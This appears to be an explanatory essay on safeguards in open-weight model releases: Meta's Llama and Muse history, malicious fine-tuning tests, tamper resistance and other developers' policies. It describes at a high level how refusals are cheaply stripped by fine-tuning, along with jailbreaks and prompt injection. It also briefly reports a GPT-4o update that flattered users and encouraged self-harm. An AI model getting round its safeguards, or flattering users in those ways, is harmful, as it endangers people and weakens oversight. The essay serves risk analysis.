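# Safeguards developers used for their own open-weight releases

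## What an open-weight release gives up

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of what distinguishes one model from another is in a long list of numbers called its weights, or parameters. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little each time. The trained weights are saved as a file. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, but it runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training at very little cost.

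Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss that its license also lets them redistribute the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of openness, from models that never leave the company, through models accessible over the internet, to releases in which weights, data and code are all public. The important threshold is the release of the weights, because the developer then loses control over what happens to the model.

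Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. Companies can keep private data on their own machines and adapt a model to a narrow task, and outside researchers can study a strong model without asking permission. The models are also good. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones now come from Chinese companies, and cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, put the general lag at less than a year and called the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature.

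### Hosted and downloaded models

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can log each request, screen it with a guard model (a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs), refuse to serve a customer, or change the model at any time.

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates how much of a model's protection can sit outside its weights. The two government bodies compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American closed models. They ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. The public can't switch off these safeguards on a hosted model, but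 a downloaded model may not have any.

Two other safeguards remain in an open-weight release because their effects are in the weights. Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Pretraining data filtering removes or reduces documents on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained. Whoever holds a copy of the weights controls whether these effects stay in that copy.

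| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees requests and can cut off a user | None; the model runs out of the developer's sight |
| Input and output filters | Screen requests and answers on the server | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Patches and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | The developer can stop new downloads; old copies keep working |
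| Refusal training | Users can try to get around it with prompts | Arrives with the file; further training can remove it |
| Pretraining data filtering | The missing knowledge stays missing | The same, until someone trains it in or supplies it |

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024)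 points out that a developer and a download site can together stop further downloads, but they cannot revoke the copies people already have.

Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. In between, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Moonshot could have added a filter for everyone who used the model until it published the weights, after which it could add one only for its own customers.

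Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety, but a host can fix a vulnerability once it discovers it. Clever prompts get past the refusals of closed models too. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models they host, and attackers have used it to remove safety behavior for a few dollars.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) to remove safeguards or add capabilities. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. People also often fine-tune models for harmless reasons, using the same tools.

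Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything, only stop it from declining. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a case in which someone used a single graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent. The result resembles a helpful-only model, which developers train to comply with every request and use for their own testing. Removing refusals can damage a model's performance, and the largest models need hardware that hobbyists don't own. The same commentary treats size as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", which seems right, since anyone with enough hardware can run the modified model as a service for others.

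Adding dangerous skill is much harder for an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt made on OpenAI's behalf, assumes an attacker with machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget. That budget describes a formidable attacker and isn't a measured minimum, so the gap between $200 and a million dollars isn't the exact difference in difficulty. Zhang treats technical sophistication, subject knowledge and financial capacity as separate attributes of an attacker. A rich group without a biologist, for example, can rent the chips and still not know which training data is any good. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model can gain dangerous skill as a by-product when someone fine-tunes it for ordinary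 science or security work.

The two kinds of tampering also interact. A model stripped of its safeguards will attempt any task, but its abilities limit how much it can help, so the same $200 buys an attacker more with each stronger release.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to strip one themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary hardware. The copies are in other people's accounts, so taking down an original doesn't remove them. I'd treat these counts as rough, because they count repositories, which can overlap in content, and because a language model sorted them without any human check on its accuracy.

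### What a developer can do

A developer that knows all this has five broad options, and it can combine most of them.

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse some requests, offer a guard model as a separate download, and forbid certain uses in the license. These safeguards depend on the user's cooperation. A business building a customer service tool has good reason to keep the guard model on. OpenAI warns such businesses that they may need to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

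Before release, a developer can fine-tune a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible, in order to measure the worst case. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The argument for it is that refusal tests are run on the version the developer publishes, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. MFT doesn't make the model itself any safer, but it helps the developer decide whether to release it.

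A developer can try to train tamper resistance into the weights, so that a safeguard survives an attacker's further training. A claim of resistance means little unless the developer reports the attack and the budget used to test it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make attacks require more resources. They doubt that developers can do even this yet, because an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

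A developer can filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. This would make tampering harder, at least for subjects that a filter can separate from useful knowledge.

A developer can instead withhold the weights. This was already a familiar choice in 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) described DeepMind keeping its Chinchilla model entirely private while OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 through APIs with filters and restrictions on users. Many developers now tie the choice to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policies require extra safeguards or no release. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognized withholding as one of the strongest safeguards available, according to Zhang, though there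 is no clear procedure for acting on that. A developer that holds back alone may also lose users to a competitor that releases its weights.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer's decision about whether to withhold a model depends heavily on what it compares the model with. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

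Suppose 100 novices attempt a dangerous task. Two succeed with a search engine, ten with the best open-weight model already available, and eleven with a new model that a developer proposes to publish. A policy with an absolute threshold of ten successes would block the release. But the marginal effect of the release is one additional success, so the developer can fairly reply that withholding the model would protect almost nobody.

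Both descriptions are correct, but each can mislead. If the developer measures against the search engine, the same release adds nine successes and no longer looks harmless. Zhang argues that marginal comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The baseline also shifts as new models are released. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds one success, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the total rises from ten successes to twenty. An absolute threshold accounts for this cumulative increase, but it can also stop a release that would have changed nothing.

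### What the evidence can show

Model cards and technical reports show only what a developer chose to disclose. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documents for ten widely downloaded model families, but they caution that developers may have used it without mentioning it. A developer's attack on its own model gives firmer evidence, but only about one attacker with one set of data and tools. The score also depends on details of the test. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine; one of the fixes concerned a biology test that had been overestimating performance. A low score on such a test is less informative than a high one, because a better attacker might have scored higher. Academic experiments on trained resistance and on pretraining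 data can isolate a method's effect by comparing models that differ only in whether they received it. But most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones developers release, and attacks the researchers picked themselves, so a success is a reason to try the method at full scale but only weak evidence that it would hold there.

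## Meta's releases, from Llama 2 to Muse Glimmer

Meta released most of its open-weight models under the name Llama until 2025 and switched to Muse in 2026. The safeguards in the weights changed little over those years. Meta trained its models to refuse harmful requests and usually advised users to add their own filters. Its testing before each release and its rules for deciding whether to release a model changed much more.

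### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of safety training for the chat versions. First, annotators wrote safe answers to hostile prompts, and Meta trained the model on these examples. Next, Meta trained a separate reward model to give safe answers higher scores, and used the scores to adjust the chat model. Finally, the researchers put an instruction to be safe and responsible before each prompt, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

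More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation, then red-teamed the models, attacking them to find weaknesses. Meta counted how many successful attack prompts one person could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The team also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but Touvron and colleagues give no scores and describe the findings only as marginal. Meta held back a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, because it hadn't had time to red-team it enough.

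Meta left websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals out of Llama 2's pretraining data, but did no further filtering. Touvron and colleagues give three reasons for this. A model trained on hateful text is better at detecting it, aggressive filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data, and the unfiltered model needed fewer examples during safety training. These reasons all concern offensive language, so they don't show whether Meta considered removing technical documents about weapons, which would involve different trade-offs.

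The red-teaming measured resistance to prompts, not to fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model whose refusals someone removed for less than $200 was a version of Llama 2. Meta had also published the base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, so a user who wanted a model without refusals could start from one of those.

The license allowed free commercial use, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. An acceptable use policy banned uses such as weapons development.

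### Llama 3 and the uplift studies

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) reports that Meta filtered its data more than it had for Llama 2. Meta removed websites with large amounts of personal information, sites it ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and sites known for adult content. The safety training again used examples of good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. It included many borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, so that the model would not learn to refuse too often.

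The main advance was in testing. Meta ran two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task when they can use a model.

In the cyber study, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges. Half were experts in offensive security and half were novices. Each volunteer first attempted one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

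In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no relevant formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model connected to web search, a collection of scientific papers and tools for running code. Outside experts scored the plans and compared their judgments to reduce individual bias. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

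These studies are better evidence than the single sentence on weapons in the Llama 2 paper, because they measured what people could do with the model. The cyber study's design even favored finding an effect, since all the participants had practiced before they got the model. But a test on a group of 31 people could miss a moderate benefit, and a written plan is only a proxy for carrying one out. The Llama 3 paper also doesn't describe any version of the model that Meta had retrained for either task, so the results apply to people who use the model as published.

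Another episode from 2024 shows how much a low score can depend on the test. Language models had scored poorly on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of hacking tests, and Meta took this as a sign that the models weren't close to disrupting cybersecurity. Google's security researchers then gave a model room to reason and basic tools such as a debugger. In *Project Naptime* (2024), they reported that this raised the top score on one group of tests from 5 percent to 100 percent without any change to the weights.

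### Llama Guard and other optional tools

Meta supplied several tools that run outside the model. The best known is Llama Guard, a small Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to label each prompt or answer as safe or unsafe and identify the type of harm. In Meta's tests, the version released with Llama 3 reduced harmful answers by 65 percent on average but also increased refusals of harmless requests.

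Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier that looks for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Code Shield scans model-written code for security flaws.

An attacker running a private copy of Llama 3 wouldn't install Llama Guard, so the tool's 65 percent reduction doesn't make the weights themselves safer. Meta generally recommended such tools as part of a larger system and left whoever deployed the model responsible for that system.

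### Llama 4 and the first framework

Meta published its first formal release rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. The rules covered catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and used capability thresholds with three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical level, withhold one at the high level, and release one at the moderate level. In 2026, Meta replaced these rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose change log describes the main standard for the upper levels as whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

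If two open-weight models could each help with the same attack, neither "uniquely" enables it. A developer could therefore meet this standard by showing that its model was no more dangerous than others people could already download.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the model card, Meta mentions pretraining data filtering as a first step against risks to children, but describes no filter for weapons knowledge. Meta writes that it used expert-designed evaluations and further red-teaming to test whether the model could meaningfully help an attacker with chemical or biological weapons, but the card gives no scores or conclusion. For cyberattacks, Meta concludes that the models don't plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but again gives no scores.

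This was less informative than the Llama 3 paper. Meta disclosed that it had tested the model for weapons risks, but not how the model performed. The safeguards were again safety training in the weights, the optional Llama tools, and a community license with an acceptable use policy.

### Code World Model

Meta published much more about its next release, Code World Model (CWM), a smaller and more specialized model. It has 32 billion parameters and is built to write code and reason about it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models that were already available: Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

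In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, of up to 15 minutes each, and two basic tools for running commands and code. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. The biology tests covered scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
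| Meta's private software exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| WMDP, multiple-choice biology questions | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| BioLP-Bench, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

CWM usually matched or trailed the other three models, though it beat two of them on BioLP-Bench. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available, rated it moderate under the 2025 framework, and released it.

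Meta's case for releasing CWM was that stronger models were already public, which is an argument about marginal risk. The same results look less reassuring as a measure of absolute risk. CWM was the weakest model in the comparison, yet it scored slightly above the human expert baseline of 22.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and gpt-oss-120b scored far above it.

Meta compared the models without retraining any of them. The report leaves out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development". A month earlier, OpenAI had published malicious fine-tuning results for gpt-oss, one of the models in Meta's comparison. Song and colleagues refer to that work, call fine-tuning a valuable direction, and say they intend to try it in future evaluations.

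A test that assumes an unskilled user is a poor fit for an open-weight release, because a malicious user without expertise can download a copy that an expert has already retrained, like the thousands of safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face. Such a test might suit a hosted model, whose users all receive the version the developer chose.

The omission's effect on the results depends on the kind of tampering. Removing refusals would probably have changed the biology scores very little, because the models rarely refused those questions. It could have changed the hacking results more, because the models sometimes offered general advice about a challenge without attempting it, which Song and colleagues thought might be an effect of safety training. They acknowledge that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning to bring out the missing behavior.

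The more serious gap concerns fine-tuning that adds skill. CWM scored below gpt-oss-120b on most tests before anyone retrained either model, but we can't tell from those scores which would be more dangerous afterward. A model built for reasoning about code could gain more from training on hacking tasks than its starting score suggests. Fine-tuning might instead have improved all four models by similar amounts and left Meta's conclusion intact, but the report contains no evidence for either possibility.

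Meta's *Code World Model License* was stricter than Llama's. It refers to noncommercial research uses, and users had to share their contact information before downloading the model from Hugging Face. In the model card, Meta warned that system-level protections alone probably wouldn't make CWM ready for production use, and that it might need further evaluation and fine-tuning. These measures could discourage careless use, but they wouldn't stop someone willing to give false information.

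### The 2026 framework

Meta revised its rules in April 2026. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes it easier for a model to count as high risk, but that classification no longer rules out release.

A model now reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta defines this as being a material factor in the outcome. Several models can be material factors in the same kind of attack, so Meta can no longer obviously avoid the rating by pointing to an equally capable competitor. It still tests comparable models for context.

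Under the old rules, Meta would not release a high-risk model. Now it can release one if it has safeguards in place and has checked that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also used to stop developing a model if its risk was rated critical, but it can now continue under similar conditions. The new rules add loss of control over AI systems as a third area of risk.

Unlike the CWM report, the new rules treat modified models as a serious concern. When Meta tests an open-weight model's safeguards, it must consider attackers who can change the model's behavior through further training. Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, it commits to training the model in the relevant dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. This is close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Meta also says it may use helpful-only versions of the model.

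Under the cybersecurity rules, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 percent in every category counts as moderate or lower risk. One that reaches 75 percent in any category must take harder, more realistic tests, and Meta treats it as high risk until they are finished. For an open-weight release, Meta must also measure these abilities after fine-tuning.

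In Meta's example of acceptable biology safeguards, a high-risk model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical adversarial attacks.

The second figure would be very hard to meet with ordinary refusal training if the attacks include fine-tuning. After the $200 attack, Llama 2 refused about one percent of harmful requests. Meta doesn't say whether the typical attacks in this example include fine-tuning, but the framework says Meta will test open-weight safeguards against further training. If it does, a high-risk model would need something stronger than refusals before Meta could publish its weights.

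The framework doesn't name a method that would be strong enough. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) describes the company's protections as data filtering, safety training and product guardrails, and says the same standards apply to open and closed models. It doesn't specify what the data filters remove, and the product guardrails aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

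### Muse Spark

The first major model under the new rules was Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026 as a hosted model behind its Meta AI assistant. Of the test results in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the chemical and biological findings matter most for a release of the weights.

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological attacks because it could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to one. It then added three kinds of protection. The model and the systems around it refuse dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter people who persistently try to misuse it, and Meta monitors users' long-term behavior for signs of a threat. With these in place, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower and launched the model.

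Two of the three protections depend on Meta seeing how people use the model, so they can't come with downloaded weights. The third, refusals, partly can, but Meta measured them on the complete hosted system, where Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0 percent of BioTIER questions. That figure doesn't measure how the weights would behave on their own, let alone after fine-tuning.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model's hacking abilities were too limited for the catastrophic scenarios in the framework. Meta added that the model was good at refusing malicious cyber requests and that the company monitored for misuse. If the weights became public, refusals and monitoring would offer much weaker protection, but the model's hacking abilities would still be limited unless someone trained it to be a better hacker.

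### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta's model card for a compressed version, lists the license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows commercial use and modification and does not restrict what people use the model for. Apache 2.0 is much more permissive than the licenses for Llama and CWM.

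Muse Glimmer didn't have to meet the requirements of Meta's 2026 framework, which apply to "Frontier AI". Meta judged that the model fell outside that definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. As a precaution, Meta still assessed the model's risks, and it rated the risk in all three areas moderate or lower.

Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta found the model roughly level with two other open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and weaker than larger open-weight models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for Gemma, 33.7 percent for Qwen and 48.0 percent for the much larger Kimi K3. Meta also ran tests on the obstacles that would hold back a real attacker, and again reached a rating of moderate or lower.

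On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens, Muse Glimmer scored 52.3 percent. The best score in Meta's 2025 comparison for CWM was 48.1 percent, from a model with almost four times as many parameters. Meta may have set up the two tests differently, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight, but a score that would have been the highest in the 2025 comparison was ordinary for a small model in 2026.

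Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from Muse Spark's. Muse Spark had received moderate or lower in both areas, and Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker, so Meta gave it the same rating. This is reasonable for the published versions. But Meta rated Muse Spark as a hosted model, and the inference skips the additional fine-tuning test that Meta's rules call for before an open-weight release.

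Meta trained safety into the weights using examples of safe behavior, reinforcement learning that penalized violations of its policies, and synthetic data that taught the model to handle private information carefully. The examples also covered how the model should behave as an agent, including resisting prompt injection and asking permission before using tools. Meta recommends that developers add their own guardrails, but the release's file list doesn't include a guard model.

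Retraining Muse Glimmer takes modest resources. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only a small set of added weights can be done on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning takes eight such cards. Meta published the uncompressed weights partly so that people could fine-tune the model. The model card reports no test of what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning it.

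### The weights of Muse Spark

In August 2026, the press reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) linked the release to his renewed commitment to open source.

Meta published the weights of a Muse Spark model on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) doesn't give the version number, but the file name of its top picture includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", so it seems very likely that Zuckerberg kept his promise. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its license has some commercial restrictions but lets many developers use it for free.

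Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta will keep its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance.

The release of Muse Spark Open is hard to reconcile with Meta's findings from April. Meta had judged that the first version of Muse Spark was likely to be high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It reduced that risk partly through monitoring, which doesn't cover downloaded copies. Yet Meta states that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release.

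This could be true in several ways. Muse Spark Open might have had a lower risk rating than the first version even before safeguards, perhaps because Meta had changed its training data or improved its tests. Meta might have found safeguards that held up well enough against fine-tuning. Or it might have decided that the risk was acceptable given the other models people could already download.

Meta's own scores give some support to the last argument. In the tests Meta published with Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 scored 48.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 59.6 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The first version of Muse Spark had scored 49.7 and 55.7 percent. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so similar knowledge was already available to anyone with the hardware to run the model. But this argument is about marginal risk, and the existence of Kimi K3 doesn't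 settle whether a model could be a material factor in a catastrophe, which is the question under the 2026 framework.

Meta's announcement doesn't explain which of these reasons applied. Meta writes that open weights raise considerations of their own and that it gave the model "additional safety post-training for that reason", but it doesn't say what the training consisted of or mention testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy. It refers readers to a separate model card for detailed results. Meta released the weights before publishing its full evaluation report, which it promised soon. The announcement also recommends software for tuning the model further.

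### Trained tamper resistance

The release documents for Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 4, CWM and Muse Glimmer report no method for training tamper resistance into the weights. The announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't report one either, but it describes the model's extra safety training too vaguely to rule one out.

| Release | Safety training in the weights | Test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy | License |
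|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Safe examples, reinforcement learning, training on more careful answers | Not reported | Community license with a use policy |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Safe examples and comparisons between answers | Not reported | Community license with a use policy |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Safety fine-tuning | Not reported | Community license with a use policy |
| CWM (2025) | Some safety training, with few details | Left out on purpose | Noncommercial research |
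| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Safe examples, reinforcement learning, privacy training | Not reported | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | "Additional safety post-training" | Not mentioned in the announcement | Muse Model License |

Only the CWM report states outright that Meta left out malicious fine-tuning tests. Meta could have run such tests on its other models without publishing them, particularly after its 2026 framework called for them. It could also have tried tamper-resistant training, dropped it because it didn't work or made the models worse, and not reported it, since companies have little reason to write about failed experiments.

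But outsiders can check some of this themselves because the weights are open. They could run attacks like the one on Llama 2 to see whether the extra training in Muse Spark Open made a difference, even if Meta never described the method.

Test scores also give some evidence about data filtering. Muse Glimmer correctly answered 86.5 percent of the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25 percent. Meta wrote in April that it filters the data its models learn from, but any filter it used for Muse Glimmer clearly left in most of the knowledge those questions cover.

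## What other developers' release documents say

Google, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Mistral and Nvidia all published open-weight models in 2025, with documents that ranged from a full discussion of safety to almost no mention of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further in 2026 by writing rules for deciding when to publish a model's weights and paying an outside group to test its main model.

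### Six developers' documents from 2025

Google disclosed the most. Its March 2025 technical report for Gemma 3 describes filtering the pretraining data for safety, then using example answers and human feedback to steer the model away from harmful responses. Google tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged that knowledge to be low. It otherwise tested lightly, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a stronger model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. Meta later reasoned the same way about Muse Glimmer. This reasoning is less reliable for open-weight models, because someone can train the weaker model until it outperforms the stronger one at a particular task.

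Google also publishes guard models called ShieldGemma. The first version, from 2024, checks text for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. A later version checks images.

Alibaba wrote little about safety in its technical report for Qwen3. It labeled its pretraining text for safety, among other qualities, and used the labels to choose and mix data, but it didn't specify which dangerous subjects it removed, if any. It put more work into a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. One version checks an answer as the main model writes it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. Alibaba also used the guard model's judgments to train a small Qwen3 model to be safer, which moves some of the filter's effect into the model's weights.

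Moonshot trained Kimi K2 against jailbreaks. People wrote a first set of prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, one model rewrote them to get around the target model's refusals, and another judged the answers. Moonshot then tested the finished model with similar automated attacks. Z.ai reported GLM-4.5's results on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, illegal activity and physical health. A high score shows that a model can recognize the safe answer, but it is weak evidence that the model will refuse a dangerous request and no evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.

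Mistral's model card for Mistral Small 3 covers benchmarks and installation but contains almost nothing on safety. The company sells a moderation service, but it runs on Mistral's servers, so a user who downloads the weights has to connect to it separately.

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano to refuse unsafe requests and common jailbreaks, and mixed in harmless prompts to limit unnecessary refusals. It also publishes guard models. Under an unusual condition in its 2025 license, users who bypassed a model's guardrails without substituting similar ones lost their rights to the model. Nvidia could enforce this legal rule against tampering only if it found out about the tampering, and the rule is unlikely to deter an attacker planning a serious crime.

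| Release | Filtering of harmful data | Refusal training | Guard model | Dangerous-capability tests | Test of a modified model | Trained tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 3 | Yes | Yes | ShieldGemma | Yes, weapons knowledge | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Safety labels; removals undisclosed | Undisclosed for the main models | Qwen3Guard | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
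| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Undisclosed | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | Undisclosed | Few details | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Mistral, Mistral Small 3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Hosted service | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano | Undisclosed | Yes | Nemotron safety guards | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

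Developers may have used safeguards that the table lists as "Undisclosed". Qwen3 declines many harmful requests, for example, so Alibaba very probably trained it to. The table describes particular releases from 2025. Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released newer models since, and their practices may have changed.

Chinese developers in particular show signs of change. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of releasing weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The article doesn't explain how they would do this, so it's unclear whether a little fine-tuning could restore the ability.

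Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent also had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. An outside test at that stage can still affect whether a developer publishes the weights.

### DeepSeek's release policy

In a 2025 *Nature* paper about its R1 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections built into a public model. It continued to publish weights, mostly under the MIT license, which permits almost any use.

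On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep releasing open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect models, and allow users to keep data on their own machines.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the policy requires separate approvals for a hosted service and a downloadable model, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website doesn't automatically qualify for an open-weight release. DeepSeek also has to test candidates for open-weight release in all four risk areas without its server-side filters.

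According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an account from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### The three tiers

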